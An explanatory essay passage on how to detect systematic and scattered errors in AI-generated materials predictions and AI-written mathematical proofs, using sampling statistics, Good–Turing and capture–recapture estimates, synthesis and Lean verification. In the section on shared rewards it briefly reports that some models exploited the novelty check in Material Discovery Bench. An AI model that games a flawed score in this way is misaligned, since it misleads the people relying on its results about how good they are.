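Suppose that for a certain class of sorted crystals, DFT's omission of random mixing makes the predicted stability wrong by 20 meV per atom. A network adds its own random errors, with a typical size of 30 meV. The average squared error is 20² + 30² = 1,300, and DFT's error accounts for 31% of it. If a better network reduces its own errors to 10 meV, the total falls to 500, but DFT's error now accounts for 80%. The predictions are more accurate, but more of the remaining error is systematic. Repeating the runs or imitating DFT more closely would not reveal this error, because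 both would give the same wrong number.

Shared data can have the same effect. If generators learn to sort mixtures from the MP-20 training set, a more capable one may learn this more faithfully. The growing similarity between language models is consistent with shared training data, but studies of those models have not established that data is the cause.

Shared rewards are another source of repeated mistakes. Hägele and colleagues emphasise inconsistent failures, but they worry that a poorly specified training objective would eventually cause most errors in very capable systems. A system that gets better at maximising a flawed score will exploit the same flaw repeatedly. In Material Discovery Bench, some models exploited the novelty check.

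The two arguments apply to different errors. Training reduces the gap between a model's answers and its target, so it tends to remove mistakes that developers can measure against that target. It doesn't remove mistakes in the target itself, whether that is a DFT energy, a database of ordered crystals or a score for novelty. The argument for persistent shared mistakes is therefore the stronger one for generators trained on ordered crystals and judged by DFT at absolute zero. Even after MatterGen's developers added a check for mixing, the one predicted material they managed to synthesize turned out to be a mixed crystal. Mistakes are more likely to become scattered once developers correct the targets as well as the models, by including mixing in the energies, removing sorted mixtures from the data and rewarding only novelty that an expert's literature search would confirm.

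## What can catch mistakes that do not repeat?

Experts can use a random sample to estimate how many mistakes remain in a long list, even if those mistakes do not repeat. To find the individual mistakes, they need to test each entry separately, without relying on similarities between mistakes. The most direct check, making the compound, is far too slow for a list as long as GNoME's.

### What repetition buys

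Suppose that one mistake, such as sorting similar metals onto separate sites, affects 20% of GNoME's 384,870 entries, and an expert draws ten at random. The chance of drawing no bad entry is 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11, and the chance of drawing exactly one is 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or 0.27. The expert therefore sees the mistake at least twice with probability

1 − 0.11 − 0.27 = 0.62

Two cases are enough to suggest a pattern, and the expert can then search the whole list for the feature they share. What the expert learns from ten entries can apply to about 77,000.

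Suppose instead that the same 20% are wrong for unrelated reasons. A sample of ten still contains two bad entries on average, and it estimates the error rate exactly as well as before. The estimate is poor in both cases, because two bad entries in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. Finding 60 bad entries in a sample of 300 would narrow that range to between 16% and 25%, and the length of the full list hardly affects these figures. But finding those 60 unrelated mistakes would not help the expert locate the other 76,900.

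This comparison assumes that the expert recognises every mistake in the sample, but repetition also makes mistakes easier to recognise. An expert might notice an unfamiliar kind of mistake only 30% of the time but never miss it after that. If 20 entries in a sample of 100 have the same fault, the expert will almost certainly notice one of them, go back over the sample and count all 20. If the 20 entries have unrelated faults, the expert will notice about six and report an error rate of 6% instead of 20%, making the list look better than it is.

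Many real causes of mistakes are less common than sorted mixtures but affect more than one entry. The table gives the chance that a mistake appears at least twice in a random sample.

| Share of the list with the mistake | Entries affected | Sample of 10 | Sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76,974 | 62% | Nearly 100% |
| 5% | 19,244 | 9% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 3,849 | 0.4% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 385 | Below 0.01% | 4% |

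A fault that spoils 385 predictions is systematic, but a sample of 300 would seldom reveal it as a pattern. If 200 faults of that size caused the 20% of entries that are bad, the sample would contain about 60 bad entries, but only about seven of the faults would appear in it more than once. Those seven would account for fewer than 3,000 of the 77,000 bad entries.

### When a sample looks clean

An expert may also check n random entries and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. The expert can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. With 300 clean entries, that limit is about 1%, or fewer than 3,900 bad entries in GNoME's list.

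If the expert recognises only a share r of the mistakes, the expert finds mistakes at the rate rp, and the bound becomes 3/(nr). For n = 300 and r = 0.3, the bound is 3/90, or 3.3%, which allows about 12,800 bad entries. The expert would have to read 1,000 entries without finding a mistake to bring the bound back down to 1%.

A clean sample gives no information about r. One way to measure r is to add to the sample some predictions that are known to be wrong and count how many the expert catches. If the expert catches six out of 20, the best estimate of r is 0.3, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.54. The bound on the error rate then lies between just under 2% and just over 8%. The test probably overstates how well the expert would catch new kinds of mistake, because somebody has already recognised the added ones. None of MatterGen's four referees raised the faults that Juelsholt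 later found in TaCr₂O₆, which is a reason to expect r to be low.

A second reviewer helps only by catching mistakes the first one misses. Two independent reviewers who each catch 30% of mistakes will together catch 51%, but two who catch the same mistakes will still catch only 30%. Adding AI reviewers may help less than adding human ones, since different language models tend to make the same errors.

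The same arithmetic, turned round, applies to the ten random GNoME entries that Cheetham and Seshadri traced to known structures in the ICSD. If the share of the list with such a relative is p, the chance that all ten have one is p¹⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 0.05^(1/10) = 0.74

so with 95% confidence at least 74% of the list, or about 285,000 entries, has a known structural relative. (The rule of three gives 70%, because it is only accurate for larger samples.)

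The count also depends on the reader recognizing the relative. One of the ten entries, Ac₄P₈S₂₈Tl₈, has a unit cell that does not look much like that of its relative, La₂P₄S₁₄Rb₄. Cheetham and Seshadri linked the two because they expected actinium to behave like lanthanum, and thallium like rubidium. A reader without that knowledge would have linked only nine of the ten entries to a relative, which lowers the bound to 61%. The space group also differed from the relative's in nine of the ten cases, so at least 61% of the list, or about 233,000 entries, probably differs in symmetry from its nearest known structure.

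### Estimating the kinds of mistake nobody has seen

Experts who have found some mistakes may want to know how many kinds they have missed. I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised an estimate for a similar problem in wartime codebreaking. If a sample contains N mistakes, and f₁ kinds of mistake appear in it exactly once, the probability that the next mistake will be of a new kind is about f₁/N. Many kinds seen only once suggest that the sample missed many others, while few are probably left if every kind has turned up several times.

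Leeman and colleagues' table of A-Lab faults lists four kinds, which appear 18, 8, 24 and 3 times. No kind appears just once, so the estimated chance that the next fault is of a new kind is 0/53. Taken literally, this means the next faulty product from the A-Lab would be certain to have one of these four faults.

That is hard to believe, mainly because of the categories. Leeman and colleagues drew them up after reading the data, and a few broad categories can easily hide a fault that occurs only once. "Very poor fit" covers 18 products whose fits may have gone wrong in different ways. At least two one-off faults are also missing from the table. In the A-Lab's plot for Mg₃NiO₄, the marks for the expected peaks do not line up with the measured peaks, which Leeman and colleagues attribute to a mistake in producing the image. The Berkeley group later found that one of its targets had been in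 the training data. Counting these two faults gives 2/55, or about 4%.

The A-Lab's failed syntheses give a higher figure. Szymanski and colleagues sorted 16 of the 17 targets that the laboratory did not obtain by the cause of the failure:

- Eleven reactions were too slow.
- Three targets probably looked stable only because of errors in the calculations.
- CaCr₂P₂O₉ did not form because an ingredient evaporated.
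- Mo(PO₃)₅ melted and came out as a glass instead of a crystal.

Two kinds of failure appear once, so the estimate is 2/16, or 12.5%. But the three calculation errors could also count as three kinds. One concerns the energy of LaMnO₃, another concerns the representation of ytterbium, and the third, for BaGdCrFeO₆, is only suspected. Counting them separately raises the estimate to 5/16, or 31%, for the same failures. Researchers can limit this effect by fixing the categories before they look at the data, or by having two people sort the failures independently.

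Good and Turing's estimate also assumes that each mistake is an independent draw. If the A-Lab's five closely related pyrochlores had been the only products with missing evidence of order, the table would have counted that fault five times, although the sample had in effect drawn it only once. Related products can therefore make a rare kind of mistake look common and push the estimate too low. The count also omits any mistake that nobody recognises.

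A second method estimates the total number of mistakes by comparing what two reviewers find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by netting some, marking them, putting them back and netting again. If half of the second catch is marked, the first net probably caught half of the fish. If two reviewers find n₁ and n₂ mistakes, with m in common, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m.

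Yamazaki and colleagues provide suitable numbers, because they compared their family-tree program with the critics' manual search for disordered parents of the A-Lab's products. The critics had named parents for 19 products and the program found them for 21, with 18 in common. The program therefore found 95% of the critics' cases, and if it finds 95% of all cases, the total is

19 × 21 / 18 ≈ 22

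The two lists together already contain 22 products, so the estimate implies that almost nothing is left to find.

But the two searches were not independent, because both relied on the ICSD. Both would miss a mixed crystal that chemists have published but the ICSD lacks, and Leeman and colleagues note that many known disordered compounds are missing from it. Their fault table marks seven other products, including four closely related phosphates, as ordered versions of known mixed crystals, but neither list names a parent for any of them. If the fault table is right about these seven, the total is at least 29.

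Shared blind spots always lower the estimated number of mistakes. Suppose a list contains 100 mistakes and two reviewers can recognise only the same 50. Working separately, each finds 40, and both find 32 of the same ones. The formula gives 40 × 40 / 32 = 50, which omits the 50 mistakes that neither reviewer can recognise.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a shared find, which was decided afterwards. For two of the 18 products found by both, the program and the critics identified different mixed crystals as the parent. Counting only the 16 on which they agreed would raise the estimated total to about 25.

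### Checks that need no pattern

Both methods estimate how much is missing without finding it. To find a particular scattered mistake, experts need a check they can run on each item separately.

| Check | What it can catch | What gets past it | What it would take for a long list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Mistakes that vary from run to run | Mistakes built into the data or the method | Computer time |
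| An independent method | Mistakes peculiar to the first method | Assumptions that both methods make | More computer time |
| Synthesis | Anything that changes what forms in the furnace | Little, but a bad recipe can look like a bad prediction | Centuries, for GNoME's list |
| Computer-checked proof (mathematics only) | Any invalid step | A formal statement that differs from the intended one | Computer time and careful reading of the statement |

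Repeated runs are the simplest check. Merchant and colleagues used a version of this check in GNoME, estimating the uncertainty of each energy with a deep ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task. When the networks disagree, at least some of them must be wrong, even if the cause is unknown.

Averaging several runs also reduces their random errors, which shrink with the square root of the number of runs if they are independent. If nine networks have independent random errors of 30 meV per atom and all inherit an error of 20 meV per atom from DFT, their average has a random error of 10 meV per atom but keeps the full 20 meV from DFT. Repeating runs also doesn't reveal isolated mistakes that stay the same in every run, such as a wrong database energy for one competing compound.

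An independent method can catch some of these stable mistakes. When Merchant and colleagues recalculated some of GNoME's compounds with r²SCAN, a more accurate form of DFT, 86.8% of the four-element compounds and 84% of the simpler ones stayed on the hull. If 13–16% of the whole list failed in the same way, the check would remove 51,000 to 62,000 entries one by one, whatever the cause of each failure. This extrapolation is rough because the list also includes compounds of five or more elements. A disagreement shows only that one of the two methods is wrong about a compound, though r²SCAN is more often right.

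But the r²SCAN runs also used ordered cells, so a sorted mixture can pass both methods. Another of the GNoME team's checks has the same limitation. GNoME's database contained 2,202 of the 3,182 compositions added to the Materials Project after the team's March 2021 snapshot, and the structures matched for 91% of the shared compositions. This is good evidence that GNoME finds what other computational chemists find, but those chemists also describe every crystal as ordered.

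A second method is therefore most useful when it does not rely on an assumption behind the first. For example, a calculation that averages over many arrangements of the atoms does not assume that they are ordered, and neutron diffraction can distinguish some metals that are hard to tell apart with X-rays.

### Making the compounds

Synthesis relies on almost none of the assumptions behind a prediction. A wrong calculated energy, an overlooked competing phase or a tendency for the elements to mix can each make the product differ from the prediction, even if the chemist did not suspect the problem beforehand.

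At the A-Lab's original pace of 58 targets in 17 days, working through GNoME's 384,870 entries would take about 309 years, or 314 using the corrected total of 57 targets. Other robotic laboratories are much faster, but at easier jobs. The review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* describes one that makes and tests an estimated 216 thin-film devices per workday, mainly solar cells that it coats from solution. At that rate, the same number of samples would take about seven years of workdays. The A-Lab has to heat each powder for hours and usually has to try several recipes.

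Even for a single compound, a failed synthesis is hard to interpret. By the corrected count, 30% of the 353 recipes that the A-Lab tried produced their targets, and the team reported two more successes only after regrinding and reheating samples by hand. A compound that does not appear after five or six recipes may be impossible to make, or it may need more time in the furnace. Successes can be doubtful too, as the dispute over the A-Lab's X-ray patterns showed.

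Synthesis becomes much more practical when combined with random sampling. At the A-Lab's pace, testing a random sample of 300 predictions would take 88 days. If 180 of them formed as predicted, then with 95% confidence at least 55% of the whole list would be right, even if nobody could explain the other 120. This estimate would not depend on experts spotting mistakes by reading, although someone would still have to identify the products correctly.

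The 300 compounds would have to be drawn at random, which is awkward in practice. The A-Lab can't handle compounds that don't survive in air, and about 32 of the 300 would contain a highly radioactive element. Leaving out both kinds of compound is sensible, but the result would then apply only to the rest of the list. Neither the A-Lab's targets nor the 34 alloys that Di Gianluca and colleagues melted were chosen at random, so neither set gives an error rate for a whole database.

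### Where a computer can check every step

Mathematicians have a check that is thorough and fast enough for long lists. Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, is a programming language in which an author writes a theorem and its proof. The computer accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how this spares mathematicians from repeatedly checking the same arguments by hand.

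A large test came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial results for 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, around 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code.

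OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement.

A wrong sign is a scattered mistake. Finding one doesn't help a reader find errors in other manuscripts, apart from those that build on the same argument. An expert who read ten of the 722 at random would have had about a 4% chance of picking any of the three affected manuscripts. If someone had tried to write the faulty argument in Lean, the computer would have rejected it at the bad step, with no need for a sample or a repeated pattern. The manuscripts without Lean code still depend on human readers.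 Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably come to light.

Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the one the author meant. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that this is the part of the job people still have to do. Xena gives a simple example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. A programmer might write this for all "natural numbers", but in Lean those include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement compiles even though it is false. This mistake would be discovered because nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because a correct proof of the wrong theorem would pass.

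The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes seconds to read, but other statements can take much more work. One Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard mathematical library. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By their count, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof.

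A month later, Xena reported that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI released one of these papers as a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question open since 1960. The paper's Lean code covers only a corollary, so the computer has not checked the main result. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and some of the code was probably just unfinished. But a reader could still have wrongly assumed that "checked in Lean" covered the main result of each of these papers.

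The computing required is modest next to three centuries of synthesis. When Anthropic asked the mathematician behind Xena to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines of code exhausted the memory of an ordinary machine but compiled on a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean itself has had a bug that could in principle have made it accept a false proof. Such a bug is systematic, and once it is fixed, anyone can run every proof again.

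Materials science has no full equivalent of the proof checkers used in mathematics, because a computer cannot work out from rules alone what a furnace will produce. A computer can check a narrower claim, such as that DFT with certain settings places a certain ordered cell on the convex hull, and anyone with enough computing time can repeat that calculation for every entry in GNoME's list. But readers take the claim to mean that somebody could make the material, which is slightly different, just as Fermat's Last Theorem becomes a slightly different statement if it includes zero. TbSmSeO₂ could pass every such check and still come out of the furnace with its two metals mixed rather than ordered.
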